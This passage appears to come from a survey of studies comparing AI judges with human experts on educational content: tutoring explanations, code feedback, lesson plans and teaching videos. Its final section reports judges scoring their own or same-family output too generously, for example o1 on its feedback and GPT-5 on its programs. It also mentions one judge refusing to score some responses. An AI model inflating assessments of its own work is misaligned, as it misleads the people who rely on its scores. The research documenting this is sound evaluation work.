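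Gemini disagreed with about 229 of the labels for depth. Only 139 explanations were labeled too shallow, so Gemini must have judged at least 90 others too shallow that were labeled deep enough. These may not be errors by Gemini, because the labels were based on the role GPT-5 was playing. An explanation was labeled shallow if that role was the teacher who leaves things out, and deep enough otherwise. Two expert teachers checked about 30% of the dataset. GPT-5 also had to keep every explanation under 400 characters, and a strict reader could find many explanations of that length too shallow.

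Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, improved greatly after fine-tuning (further training on labeled examples). Irigoyen and colleagues suggest that focus and depth depend on conventions that a model can learn from the labels but not from a prompt alone. That is plausible, but Llama may also have learned to recognize GPT-5's characters by their style, which wouldn't help it judge explanations from other sources.

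In *EduIllustrate* (2026), 20 experts scored 30 illustrated explanations on seven criteria. An AI judge's scores had a Spearman correlation with theirs of at least 0.80 on logical coherence and on whether the diagram fitted the problem, about 0.7 on teaching effectiveness, and about 0.4 on page layout. The experts agreed with each other well on coherence (alpha of at least 0.80), less well on teaching effectiveness (about 0.65), and poorly on layout (about 0.30). Their disagreement accounts for part of the judge's lower correlations, but the judge also missed overlapping elements and misplaced labels that people readily noticed.

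These results and Irigoyen's agree on logic and correctness. They differ on teaching quality, where *EduIllustrate*'s judge did fairly well and Gemini did badly on depth. One reason may be that *EduIllustrate*'s judge only had to rank explanations as the experts did, whereas Gemini also had to put the cutoff in the right place.

### Feedback on students' programs

Programming teachers were among the first to compare AI judges with experts on generated feedback. In *Open Source Language Models Can Provide Feedback*, Koutcheme, Hellas and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 answer yes-or-no questions about 150 messages that GPT-3.5 had written to students whose code failed its tests. An experienced programming teacher had already answered the same questions. GPT-4's agreement with the teacher (kappa) was 0.48 on whether a message mentioned every real problem and 0.40 on whether it avoided inventing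 problems. Agreement was only 0.22 on whether a message mentioned at least one real problem, which 85% of the messages did.

GPT-4 accepted about 95% of the complete messages, but also about half of the incomplete ones and slightly over half of those with an invented problem. Koutcheme and colleagues advised against relying on it to approve a single message before a student sees it, but thought it could help compare prompts or models over many messages, alongside human ratings. Chen, Haldar and colleagues found in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) that a later OpenAI model, o1, also scored its own feedback higher than people did.

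GPT-4 had to find a bug itself to tell whether a message had missed it. The course also used Dart, a less common language that GPT-4 probably knew less well than Python. Koutcheme, Hellas and colleagues then switched to Python in *Evaluating Language Models for Generating and Judging Programming Feedback* (2024). Their judge models either described the bug themselves before grading or received a correct description. They found that the best open models of the time judged nearly as well as OpenAI's.

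Human ratings of GPT-4o's bug explanations show that a judge needs to check whether feedback mentions problems that don't exist or don't matter, as well as whether it identifies the bug. The explanations identified the bug 98% of the time, but only 44% avoided mentioning such problems. A judge that checks only for the right answer would pass nearly all of them.

In *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*, an AI judge scored 100 generated answers, using an expert's answer as a reference. It matched an expert's score exactly 55% of the time and came within one point (out of 5) 92% of the time. Weighted kappa was 0.66, and the Spearman correlation was 0.80.

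These figures look much better than GPT-4's from 2024, but the researchers had refined the judge's prompt on the same 100 answers. A prompt adjusted to fit one expert's scores will usually fit new answers less well. The sample was also unusual, since half of the answers were padded with filler and half were short and incomplete. Missing points are easy to see in a comparison with an expert's answer, so ordinary answers may be harder to score.

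### Lessons and learning activities

A lesson plan is much longer than a tutoring reply, and its quality depends on how the parts fit together. For *SciEval*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) collected 273 science lessons for American schools, averaging about 5,900 words each. The lessons came from established curriculum programs, so the dataset tests how well models judge lessons in general, not AI-generated ones. Each lesson has a score from 0 to 3 on each of 13 criteria from EQuIP, a rubric for checking materials against US science standards, for a total of 3,549 scores.

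Two science education researchers produced the scores by taking them from official EQuIP reviews of whole units and looking for the evidence in those reviews that concerned each lesson. During training, they coded the same 29 lessons twice, with two meetings in between to settle disagreements. Their kappa rose from 0.23 to 0.72, partly because they had just discussed those lessons. Kappa was 0.86 on 24 lessons that both coded during the main round. They had learned to extract scores consistently, but two experts reading the lessons themselves might still disagree.

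The AI judges agreed poorly with the experts. Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.04 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.06 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.16 for Qwen3-4B, the best of the models before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Qwen with extra examples of the rarer low scores raised its kappa to 0.26. All of these were small or lightweight models, which Li and colleagues chose partly because they had the resources to train and run them. A strong model from late 2026 could do much better.

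The "thinking" version of Qwen3-4B would have ranked first on percent agreement, since it matched the reference score 54% of the time. But its weighted kappa was zero, and its results are exactly those of a model that gives every item the same score.

Part of the difficulty came from the reference scores, 42% of which were 0. A 0 meant that the official review contained no traceable evidence about that lesson on that criterion, and the lesson alone doesn't show what the reviewers chose to mention. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly didn't give 0s where the reference had them, which lowered their kappa whether or not they interpreted the lesson correctly.

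Li and colleagues also compared three prompts on two models. The longest used the technical language of the science standards and included scored examples, the second left out the examples, and the simplest also left out the technical language. The simplest prompt did best overall, giving Qwen its highest accuracy and kappa. With Llama 3.1 8B, it raised exact agreement from 33% to 44% but gave the lowest weighted kappa of the three prompts, 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the technical prompt without examples. A larger model might make better use of a long rubric, so a short prompt is worth testing but may not do best.

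The models also had to quote evidence from the lesson, and fine-tuning made them worse at this. About 36% of the sentences Qwen cited resembled the evidence in the reference record, compared with 28% for the fine-tuned version with the best scores. In one example, both versions gave the correct score and quoted relevant text but pointed to the wrong pages, so a teacher checking the score would have had to search the document.

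AI judges appear far more successful in *Judging the Judges*, another study that used EQuIP. On average, two experts agreed with 87% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores, 84% of GPT-4o's and 37% of Claude Sonnet 4's. But the study's design favored generous judges. All 12 units came from well-regarded published programs, so a high score was nearly always defensible. The experts also saw each model's score and marked only whether they agreed, so they may have accepted scores they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

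Gemini gave the units an average score of 2.96 out of 3, GPT-4o gave 2.81 and Claude gave 2.18. A program that gave every unit a 3 would probably have done about as well as Gemini. The experts accepted 82% of Claude's written reasons, so they mostly agreed with what it noticed but objected to how heavily it marked the units down.

The scores that Li and colleagues took from official reviews offer a rough check, because many of those lessons came from the same kinds of published program. Leaving out the zeros, these scores average about 2.5, roughly midway between Claude's and GPT-4o's averages. This suggests that reviewers who aren't responding to a model's score give much lower scores than Gemini, and that 37% may understate how well Claude would do in a fairer test. However, the lessons and criteria differ, so the comparison doesn't show that Claude was right.

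The abstract also gives the wrong number of model outputs. Twelve units, three models and nine rubric items make 324, not 648. The methods section correctly gives 648 as the number of expert judgments, since two experts each reviewed 324 outputs.

Those two experts didn't always agree. Their kappa was about 0.29 for physical science and 0.49 for earth science. In one third-grade lesson, children build sculptures that balance on a point. One expert thought it deserved a 3 because the children predict, test and revise. The other gave it a 1 because nothing prompts the children to use ideas such as force and the lesson could turn into arts and crafts, so no judge could match both scores.

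*Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) found even less variation in a judge's scores, this time for AI-generated maths and science activities. Four Gemini models produced the 120 activities, each using three set-ups that ranged from a single simple prompt to a group of agents discussing drafts. The judge, an unnamed model, scored the activities on four criteria with a maximum total of 11. Every activity got full marks for matching its learning objective and for active learning, and average totals ranged only from 9.9 to 10.6. On a longer rubric with 17 criteria, the averages were between 65.5 and 67.8 out of 68.

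Twenty teachers used the short rubric to rate activities from the three set-ups, all generated with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their average totals were 9.05, 9.55 and 10.05. The judge ranked the set-ups in the same order, giving them 10.1, 10.2 and 10.6. This is weak evidence that the judge can rank generators, because a random order of three would match one time in six. The teachers' totals also didn't differ significantly between set-ups, and the teachers agreed with each other no more than expected by chance (kappa −0.02).

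The teachers' written comments were more informative than anyone's scores. The teachers complained about handouts that needed a lot of editing, timings that seemed far off, and a plan that left out the requested adaptations for different students. They were most enthusiastic about the discussing agents, whose activities often came with a worksheet and a realistic setting such as town planning. The judge rated nearly every activity at the top of the scale, so its scores couldn't reflect much of this.

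### Which criteria judges match, and whether newer models help

AI judges come closest to experts on qualities they can check against the text or common knowledge. Accuracy is the clearest example at school level, and agreement is also good on logical order and warmth of tone. Agreement is weaker on whether an explanation goes deep enough, stays on the point or helps a student learn. Experts often disagree about these qualities too, but that doesn't fully explain the weaker agreement, since Cho's tutors agreed with each other as much on usefulness as on caring.

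A stronger model judges better on only some criteria. Irigoyen's comparison is the most direct evidence, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B judged the same explanations with the same instructions. Gemini made far fewer mistakes in judging whether explanations were factually correct and at the right level for the student. The two models were almost equal at judging irrelevant material, and Gemini was slightly worse at judging depth. For those last two criteria, showing the small model labeled examples helped far more than switching to the large one.

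*LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026) tested a newer judge, GPT-5, on the related task of marking exam-style answers. GPT-5's marks had a concordance of 0.81 with a human marker's. Concordance is like correlation, but it also falls when one marker is consistently more generous. GPT-5 agreed more closely with the marker when simply asked for a mark than when a pipeline broke the marking into steps, so elaborate instructions don't always help a large model.

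In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and an econometrics expert scored 50 answers about cause and effect, and their scores agreed with a kappa of 0.79. Opus 4.7 had written the answers, and the expert was the study's author, who scored them without seeing the judge's results. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored models' responses to risk tests. The two judges agreed with two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, although Sonnet 4.5 refused to score 12 responses.

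These results are better than most of those for teaching material, but the questions were probably easier to settle. A marker can usually decide in advance what an exam answer must contain. How much to tell a twelve-year-old about the tilt of Earth's axis depends on the child and on what the class has already covered, and even a newer model lacks that information unless someone puts it in the prompt.

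## How well vision-language judges match experts on animations and video

AI judges have so far matched experts less closely on teaching videos than on much of the written material. The most detailed evidence comes from EduVideoBench, a benchmark by Lee and colleagues in which specialists and two VLM judges scored the same clips. The judges' scores correlated with the specialists' at 0.39 across all clips, but at only 0.21 to 0.31 among clips from the same video generator.

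### Experts and judges on the same clips

The benchmark's 215 prompts cover seven subjects and range from the first school years to college. Some test whether a video's content is correct, such as whether the formula for water has a legible subscript. Others test whether the video follows principles of multimedia teaching, performs a task such as demonstrating a procedure, or suits the age group. Lee and colleagues gave every prompt to five generators, using the versions available in February 2026, and got 1,070 clips.

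Two specialists per subject scored the clips independently, mostly on a five-point rubric, without knowing which generator had made them. Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-4o scored the clips for 192 of the prompts on a scale from 1 to 10. Each model received eight frames per clip and no audio. The table gives each generator's total on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Generator | Experts | Judges | Difference |
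|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.6 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Sora 2 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Kling 3.0 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

The experts and the judges agreed on the two best generators and the worst one. They disagreed only on how to rank Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0, which the experts had scored almost equally.

The judges were more generous than the last column suggests, because about 32% of each total comes from measures they didn't score, such as refusal of harmful prompts. On the rest, they scored about 0.21 to 0.29 higher than the experts. Converting the scores to a common scale accounts for 0.04 to 0.08 of that gap. An expert's lowest score, 1 out of 5, became 0, while a judge's lowest, 1 out of 10, seems from the published averages to have become 0.1. Even after correcting for this, the judges were clearly lenient.

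Disagreement among the experts doesn't explain the low correlation. The two experts' scores correlated at 0.55 to 0.80 in the eight subject groups and at 0.40 on prompts that belonged to no subject. Even where the experts correlated at only 0.55, a third expert like them should correlate at about 0.62 with their average, compared with 0.39 for the judges. The comparison is a little unfair to the judges, because their figure pools all the subjects and so includes any differences in strictness between pairs of experts. All 18 experts were also co-authors who had helped to refine the prompts and reference answers, so they may have agreed more than outside experts would.

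The correlations also varied greatly with what a prompt tested.

| What the prompts tested | Clips | Gemini 3 Flash and experts | GPT-4o and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct content | 302 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Multimedia principles and video design | 65 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Teaching functions, such as demonstration | 175 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Formats, such as a step-by-step tutorial | 208 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
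| Current rather than outdated knowledge | 65 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Fit to the age group | 35 | 0.70 | 0.32 |

The paper's main text says the judges did relatively well on content, but these figures, from its appendix, show the opposite. For written explanations, by contrast, factual accuracy was among the criteria that Gemini 2.5 Pro judged best. Lee and colleagues suggest that on short-answer prompts the judges in effect gave only full, half or no marks, which fits poorly with the experts' finer-grained scores. That can't be the whole explanation, since only 16 of the 61 content prompts had short answers. The experts and the judges both ranked Wan 2.6 first and Wan 2.2 last on content, so the judges could evidently tell which generator was more accurate overall, even though they could hardly tell which of its clips were accurate.

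The two judges agreed with each other much more than with the experts. For items from the same generator, the judges' scores correlated at 0.49 to 0.64, although they differed by more than two points out of ten on 16% to 23% of items. Much of the judges' agreement therefore reflected something the experts didn't share, so a second VLM's approval adds less reassurance than it seems to.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether a judge favored its own company's video model. GPT-4o scored clips about 0.18 higher than Gemini did. The main text reports this gap on a ten-point scale, but the appendix shows that the scale runs from 0 to 1, so the gap is equivalent to nearly two points out of ten. If GPT-4o favored OpenAI's Sora 2, the gap should have been wider for Sora 2's clips. It was 0.173, within the range of 0.166 to 0.188 for pairings from different companies, and a statistical test found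 no significant favoritism (p > 0.10). This is reassuring about two pairings, but it doesn't test whether a model favors its own writing, because neither judge had made the videos.

### Ranking generators and choosing clips

A pooled correlation gives a judge credit for noticing that one generator is better than another. Suppose an expert and a judge score four clips from each of two generators:

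| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert** | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 4, 5, 4, 5 |
| **Judge** | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 5, 5, 4, 4 |

The correlation between judge and expert scores is 0.85 across all eight clips but exactly 0 within each generator, so the judge would not help someone who had already bought generator B choose among its clips.

EduVideoBench is a milder case. Wan 2.2's clips were so poor that the experts gave many of them the lowest score, and a judge could raise its pooled correlation just by marking them down. The correlation within one generator is also lower because its clips vary less in quality, as would happen with tutoring replies. But a teacher who uses one generator sees only that narrower range, so the lower figure is the relevant one.

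We can turn it into a rate of correct choices. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, a judge whose scores correlate at r with the experts' will put two random clips in the experts' order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This gives 57% to 60% for correlations of 0.21 to 0.31, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Choosing between drafts of the same video may be harder still. EduVideoBench's results can't show whether it is, because each generator made only one clip per prompt, but Landesberg's judge did worse among chat answers to the same prompt.

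A more recent judge was also less reliable when its scores were close. In *ManimCode*, Liang and Liao (2026) trained a small model to write animations in Manim, a Python library for drawing mathematical scenes, and used Gemini 3.8 Flash to score the results from 1 to 5. One annotator, who didn't know which system had made which video, then compared 98 pairs and chose the video better suited for teaching. Where the judge's scores differed by at least half a point, the annotator agreed with the judge on 79% of the pairs that weren't ties. Where they differed by less than a quarter of a point, agreement was 29%.

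The 29% agreement comes from one annotator and few pairs, so it is safer to conclude that small differences in score carried no useful information than that the judge's recommendations should be reversed. Averages over many clips did better, with the judge's ranking matching the annotator's preferences in three of four comparisons between systems. Someone using such a judge on single animations could treat scores within a quarter of a point as ties.

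General video benchmarks show a similar pattern. In *MSBench* (2026), which tests videos made from multi-shot scripts, most automatic measures matched human judgments more closely when comparing systems than when scoring single videos. The physical plausibility measure matched human judgments least closely on single videos but still separated the systems well. Replacing the VLM judge with one from another model family barely changed the ranking of systems but changed some single-video scores more.

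*StudioBench* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its judge agreed with the average of three raters about as closely as a person did. Even among films made for the same task, agreement was around 0.9 on most tasks, though it was much lower on some hard ones. However, those films came from different models, and large differences between models are easier to see than differences between one model's drafts.

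### What still frames leave out

A still frame doesn't show how long a label stayed on screen, so a judge given eight frames can see that a step appeared but not whether a student had time to take it in. The frames also contain no narration, so the judge can't tell whether the voice is too fast, contradicts the picture or comes too late.

Frames also lose some of the order and direction of events. A triangle that turns 90 degrees clockwise ends in the same position as one that turns 270 degrees counterclockwise, so a judge that sees only the beginning and the end can't tell a correct lesson on rotation from an incorrect one. *See Before You Code* describes a similar problem with layout, where labels collide while moving between two frames that are each tidy. To avoid this, the paper's animation system, OmniManim, checks the predicted positions at three points in between during training. Without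 this check, its score for smooth, coherent motion fell from 0.80 to 0.75.

The experts who worked with Lee and colleagues complained about several of these things. One wrote that a video "moved too quickly for the steps to register." Others reported that narration and visuals didn't line up, or that labels were unreadable. Only the unreadable labels would show in a single frame. Comparing frames can also reveal some failures of movement. For example, Kling 3.0 was asked to show a cube unfolding into a flat net, but it produced a clip in which nothing unfolded. Frames from the beginning and end would have been enough to see this.

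Missing motion and sound probably don't account for most of the disagreement on EduVideoBench. Gemini's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.70 on fit to the age group, which includes pacing, but at only 0.07 on content, much of which is visible in stills. If missing motion were the main problem, we would expect lower agreement on age fit than on content, although the 0.70 figure comes from only 35 clips. Lee and colleagues left out Gemini 3 Pro, which accepts video directly, because of cost and the state of its API, so we don't know how much the full clips would have helped.

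Judges can miss errors even in a single image, as *EduIllustrate*'s judge did with overlaps and misplaced labels. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, irrelevant features strongly swayed text judges, so decoration could mislead vision-language judges too. A school could test this by adding a polished title card and background to ten clips, leaving the explanations unchanged, and seeing whether the judge's accuracy scores rise.

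Giving the judge the whole video, with sound, removes some of these blind spots. Dong and colleagues found the full video better than a transcript but didn't compare it with a set of frames. Outside education, *ORAV* (2026) tested judges on generated video with sound. Gemini 3.1 Pro, given a plain prompt and shown each pair in both orders, agreed with five expert annotators on 72% of comparisons. A structured evaluator, which the researchers had developed on other examples, agreed on 86%. With only 38 test cases, the size of the gap is uncertain. In a separate comparison where both methods used the same judge model and prepared evidence, the structured procedure beat a simple prompt by about 7 percentage points. Access to the video may therefore matter less than checking it systematically.

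One way to judge a video is to divide the work between models. In one of the three judging panels for *VibeVideoBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol examines between 24 and 300 frames, while Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash processes the full-length video with its soundtrack. GPT-5.6 Sol also receives Qwen's notes on the sound, so it may be able to detect when the narration contradicts the picture.

Some properties don't need a judge. Lee and colleagues used ordinary software to measure speech rate, the amount of text on screen and the number of scene changes per minute, with different limits for each age group. Narration had to run at 80 to 110 words per minute for the youngest children and 160 to 220 for college students. Such limits are debatable, but the measurement produces the same result every time and doesn't depend on which frames a judge saw.

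### Training a scorer on human ratings

Another approach is to train a scorer for one narrow kind of video. For *EduVQA*, Chen, Bu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,130 clips of early mathematics, made by ten generators from 113 prompts about numbers, geometry, measurement and probability. Nineteen trained annotators rated each clip's visual quality and whether it matched its prompt, down to single words. The resulting dataset, EduAVQABench, has more than 310,000 annotations. A clip can look good and still teach the wrong number, for example by showing four blocks when the prompt asks for three.

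General-purpose scorers that hadn't been trained on these ratings predicted them poorly. Four of them, including CLIP, an older model that measures how well a picture fits a text, had rank correlations of only 0.27 to 0.46 with the annotators on whether a clip matched its prompt. Three general-purpose scorers reached 0.63 to 0.73 after training on part of the dataset. EduVQA, the scorer designed for the dataset, reached 0.76 on prompt match and 0.87 on visual quality. For comparison, a single annotator's ratings correlated at 0.76 and 0.81 with the average of all annotators, although that average included the annotator's own ratings.

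These figures are also pooled. The ten generators ranged from early research models that produced tiny, jerky video to commercial systems such as Kling. Clips from every generator appeared in both the training and test sets, so a scorer could do well partly by learning what each generator's output usually looks like. On two other collections of generated video, EduVQA's correlations fell to between 0.41 and 0.59.

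The comparison also didn't include a model such as Gemini or GPT prompted with a rubric, so it can't show whether training beats prompting a strong current model. The annotators rated whether the clips showed what the prompt asked for, which is necessary for teaching well but doesn't measure it. A trained scorer may be worth the cost of the ratings for a publisher that makes thousands of counting videos with the same few generators, but a teacher who needs one video on the seasons would get little from it.

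### When people don't agree about the videos

If human raters don't agree with each other, an AI judge can't be shown to match them. In *ManimAgent*, Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked 54 volunteers from graduate programs to rate short animations of sections from scientific papers. Two or three people judged whether each video was usable without major repair. They were unanimous on 59% of the videos, but because most votes were positive, this agreement was no better than chance (Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was −0.01). On five-point scales for specific qualities, the intraclass correlation was 0.33 for the flow of the animation, 0.24 for visual design and 0.10 or less for the other three.

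GPT-5.5, which scored four frames per animation, also agreed poorly with these raters. On 37 videos, its scores had a correlation of −0.17 with the average human ratings, and its pass/fail decisions had a kappa of −0.07 with the human votes. With so few videos, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.47 to 0.16. Jiang and colleagues sensibly based their main conclusions on the human ratings. But the result doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is a bad judge of usability, because the human votes were mostly noise and even a perfect judge would have failed to match them.

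The ratings might still support a narrower test. If the intraclass correlations describe single raters, the average of three raters would have a reliability of about 0.60 for flow, and a judge's scores could correlate with that average at up to 0.77. Averages over many videos can also be informative. The system's animations were judged usable in about 62% of votes when its memory of earlier tasks was empty and in 85% when it held 200 entries. A judge could be tested on whether it ranks versions of the system in the same order as the votes do, although seven versions are too few for a strong test.

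Asking people more specific questions would probably give a better reference. Two people may disagree about whether an animation is "usable" but agree that a formula is wrong or a label is cut off. Jiang and colleagues' raters could mark such faults from a fixed list. Researchers could also plant known faults in good animations and count how many a judge finds. Knowledge of the subject and detailed reference answers may help too. The experts who rated EduVideoBench had both and agreed far better, but they were also comparing generators of very unequal quality, while most of the animations in *ManimAgent* came from variants of one system.

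Students' ratings can differ from a judge's for other reasons. In *See Before You Code*, Claude Opus 4.6 judged animations for 500 teaching requests, and 20 undergraduates rated a subset of 60. The table compares GPT-5.4 writing the animation alone, an earlier multi-agent system called Code2Video, and OmniManim. All figures are out of 100, and the judge's ranges cover versions of a system built on different models.

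| | GPT-5.4 alone | Code2Video | OmniManim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, judge | 61 | 72–75 | 84–85 |
| Accuracy, students | 92 | 90 | 93 |
| Clarity, judge | 64 | 71–73 | 73–75 |
| Clarity, students | 86 | 73 | 86 |
| Engagement, judge | 60 | 54–56 | 85–87 |
| Engagement, students | 61 | 59 | 73 |

The judge, Claude, and the undergraduates ranked the systems alike on engagement. The judge found large differences in accuracy, but the students found almost none, perhaps because they missed errors that the judge caught. That explanation is less convincing for clarity, where the judge rated Code2Video above GPT-5.4 alone and the students rated Code2Video 12 points lower. Students are a reasonable authority on whether an animation was clear, so the judge's clarity scores look doubtful here.

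Some rankings of video generators have no human check of this kind. In their survey of earlier benchmarks, Lee and colleagues list PhyEduVideo, a set of 205 prompts for physics teaching, as scored by a VLM alone, along with two general benchmarks, PhyWorldBench and VideoThinkBench. *ManimCode* used a single annotator, while *See Before You Code* and *ManimAgent* relied on students and volunteers. Of these educational benchmarks, only EduVideoBench compared its judges with specialists in teaching the subject.

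### Similar scores, poorer reasons

A judge may give the right score and still be little help to the person who has to fix the video. Audio description, the narration that tells blind viewers what is on screen, is a good test because its timing matters as much as its content. In *Toward Scalable Audio Description Quality Control*, Do, Barajas and colleagues (2026) collected three descriptions for each of ten videos, three of which were educational. Three accessibility experts scored the descriptions on six criteria, and another 25 people and 19 vision-language models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then did the same.

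The best VLMs came about as close to the experts' scores as the 25 people did. But 21 of the 25 were graduate students with no experience of audio description and only a short orientation, so this is a lower standard than it sounds. The scoring also gave partial credit for being one point off, so a rater who chose scores near the middle of the scale could do fairly well. The VLMs were weakest at judging whether a description should fit into a gap in the dialogue or pause the video, even though they received the video, a transcript and the start and end times of every description.

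The models' reasons were often too vague to use. GPT-4o mini wrote that descriptions were "generally well-timed but occasionally experience slight mistiming," without saying where. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that some descriptions could fit into pauses in the dialogue, but the clip had no pauses. A human rater of one of the same videos noted that a description of a character's stance came slightly too early, before a spacecraft approached. An editor can use that comment to fix the timing even if the rater's score is off by a point.

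Models that were better at answering questions about videos were not better at rating the descriptions. Among seven models with published scores on Video-MME, a general test of video understanding, GPT-4o mini scored lowest but was the best rater, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash scored highest but ranked near the bottom as raters. The rank correlation between Video-MME score and rating performance was −0.75, or −0.40 without the two Gemini models, whose developer reported their Video-MME scores. Seven models are too few to establish that better video understanding makes a model a worse judge, but the result is a good reason to test a judge on the actual task.

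Do and colleagues recommend asking the judge for evidence such as timestamps, which their own prompt didn't require. For an animation about the seasons, the judge might report that at 14 seconds the narrator mentions Earth's tilt while the animation shows Earth moving closer to the Sun. A teacher can check this by watching a few seconds of the video, and has reason to trust the judge less if the report is wrong.

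## Preference for a model's own kind of writing

If a school uses GPT-5 both to generate explanations and to score them, self-preference may inflate the scores. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own output higher than its quality warrants. Family preference is the same tendency towards output from models of the same developer or line. Either can change which of two products scores higher or allow a weak explanation to be used in class.

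### Telling bias from a deserved score

A model that scores its own output highly may be right, so its scores alone can't show whether it favors itself. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B answered the same 500 prompts and each then judged the pairs of answers. Qwen preferred its own answers 52.3% of the time, while Llama preferred Qwen's 50.0% of the time, which taken alone would suggest that Qwen favored itself. But a panel of three other models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, and by that standard Qwen slightly underrated its own answers. Differences of two points on 500 prompts could be chance, and in a separate check the panel agreed with people on only 74% of the pairs.

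The judge's scores for other models' work also need to be compared with expert ratings, because the judge may score all work too high. Suppose experts give GPT-5's explanations an average of 4.0 out of 5 and another generator's 3.5. If GPT-5 as judge gives them 4.5 and 4.0, both scores are 0.5 too high and there is no self-preference. If it gives them 4.5 and 3.6, its score for its own work is 0.5 too high and its score for the other's is 0.1 too high, a self-preference of 0.4. Measuring this takes a fair number of ratings. If the gap between judge and expert typically has a standard deviation of about one point across items, 50 items from each generator give a standard error of 0.2 for the self-preference estimate, and a preference of 0.4 would be only just distinguishable from chance.

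Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, make the same comparison with a regression, which can handle many models at once. In simplified form, it is

judge's score = a + b × human score + g (if the judge wrote the answer) + f (if a related model wrote it)

Here a is the judge's general leniency, b is how closely its scores follow the human ones, g is self-preference, and f is family preference. With a at 0, b at 0.8 and g at 0.25, an answer that people score at 0.5 gets 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if an unrelated model did.

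When software can check whether an answer is right, for example by running a program against tests, that check can replace the human ratings. Researchers can also pair answers that independent judges scored equally and see which ones the judge being tested picks. The studies below use all of these methods, and each method has its own weak point.

### o1 and nine teaching assistants

The most direct evidence on teaching material comes from Chen and colleagues, who studied feedback for Python beginners. Students had described in plain English what a short piece of code did, such as counting how often a word appears in a list. OpenAI's o1 wrote feedback on 90 of their answers. Nine teaching assistants wrote 30 messages each, so every answer got one message from o1 and three from teaching assistants.

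Three researchers scored all 360 messages without knowing who had written them. They gave 0 to 2 points for each of five things: acknowledging what the student got right, identifying a real problem, offering useful guidance, not giving away the answer, and sounding conversational. They practiced on three batches of 20 messages, refining the rubric as they went, and each scored the rest alone. The median of their three scores was the reference. o1 then scored the same messages with the finished rubric but without the practice.

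On total scores, weighted kappa was 0.55 to 0.58 between any two human raters, and 0.31 to 0.41 between o1 and each human rater. o1 did worst at judging whether a message identified a real problem, where its kappa with the human raters was 0.14 to 0.28, compared with 0.44 to 0.46 between human raters.

o1 scored its own messages higher than people did and the assistants' messages lower. People also thought that o1 wrote better feedback than most of the assistants. They gave its messages an average of 8.50 out of 10, compared with 7.91 for the assistants, and only two of the nine assistants beat it. The bias therefore enlarged a real difference. A department relying on o1's scores would have been right that o1 beat the average assistant, but would have overestimated by how much.

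It would also have misjudged individual assistants. People gave the best assistant 9.63 and another 7.03, but o1 rated the two about equally. Self-preference can't explain that mistake, because o1 had written neither set of messages.

o1 was too generous to itself on acknowledging correct work, identifying problems and not giving away the answer. The last of these could do the most harm in a first filter. The raters considered a message unusable if it got 0 on any criterion, and a message that hands over the full answer gets 0. An inflated score there would let the message through, and the student would have nothing left to work out.

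This study can't show that o1 recognized or preferred its own writing in particular. No other model wrote messages, so o1 may favor AI writing in general. Its messages averaged 61 words, compared with 35 for the assistants', and o1 may have scored them higher for the extra detail. The human raters had written the rubric, and they may have recognized the model's messages by their style. o1 dates from late 2024, so the size of the effect may differ for current judges.

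### How strong the preference is, and in which models

Outside education, researchers have tested more judges and found preferences in both directions. Spiliopoulou and colleagues had people and nine models from 2023 and 2024 score 5,364 answers on six criteria. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low, mainly on whether they stayed faithful to a source text. Claude and GPT judges also favored answers from other models in their family, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't. The effects were around 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1, which matters because most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.00, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were only about 0.02 apart.

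Noise in the human ratings could have produced part of this pattern. Agreement between the three raters averaged an alpha of 0.28, which implies a reliability of roughly 0.54 for their mean score. At that reliability, the regression removes only about half of a strong model's real advantage and attributes the rest to self-preference. For the same reason, a weak model can appear biased against its own writing. Noise doesn't easily explain why an older model like GPT-3.5 Turbo favored itself, or why Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored Claude 2. The main results also held when scores from other model families replaced the human ones.

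In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) use criteria that software can check instead of noisy human ratings. Twelve models wrote answers, then judged their own and each other's by deciding whether each answer met each criterion. One set of criteria came from simple instructions such as "no commas," and another from tests that a program had to pass. The researchers counted how often each judge wrongly passed an answer on a criterion it had failed. The table divides each judge's rate for its own answers by its rate for unrelated models' answers, so 1 means no self-preference. The last column covers medical chat, where software can't check the criteria and the reference was a majority vote of five models.

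| Judge | Simple instructions | Programs | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
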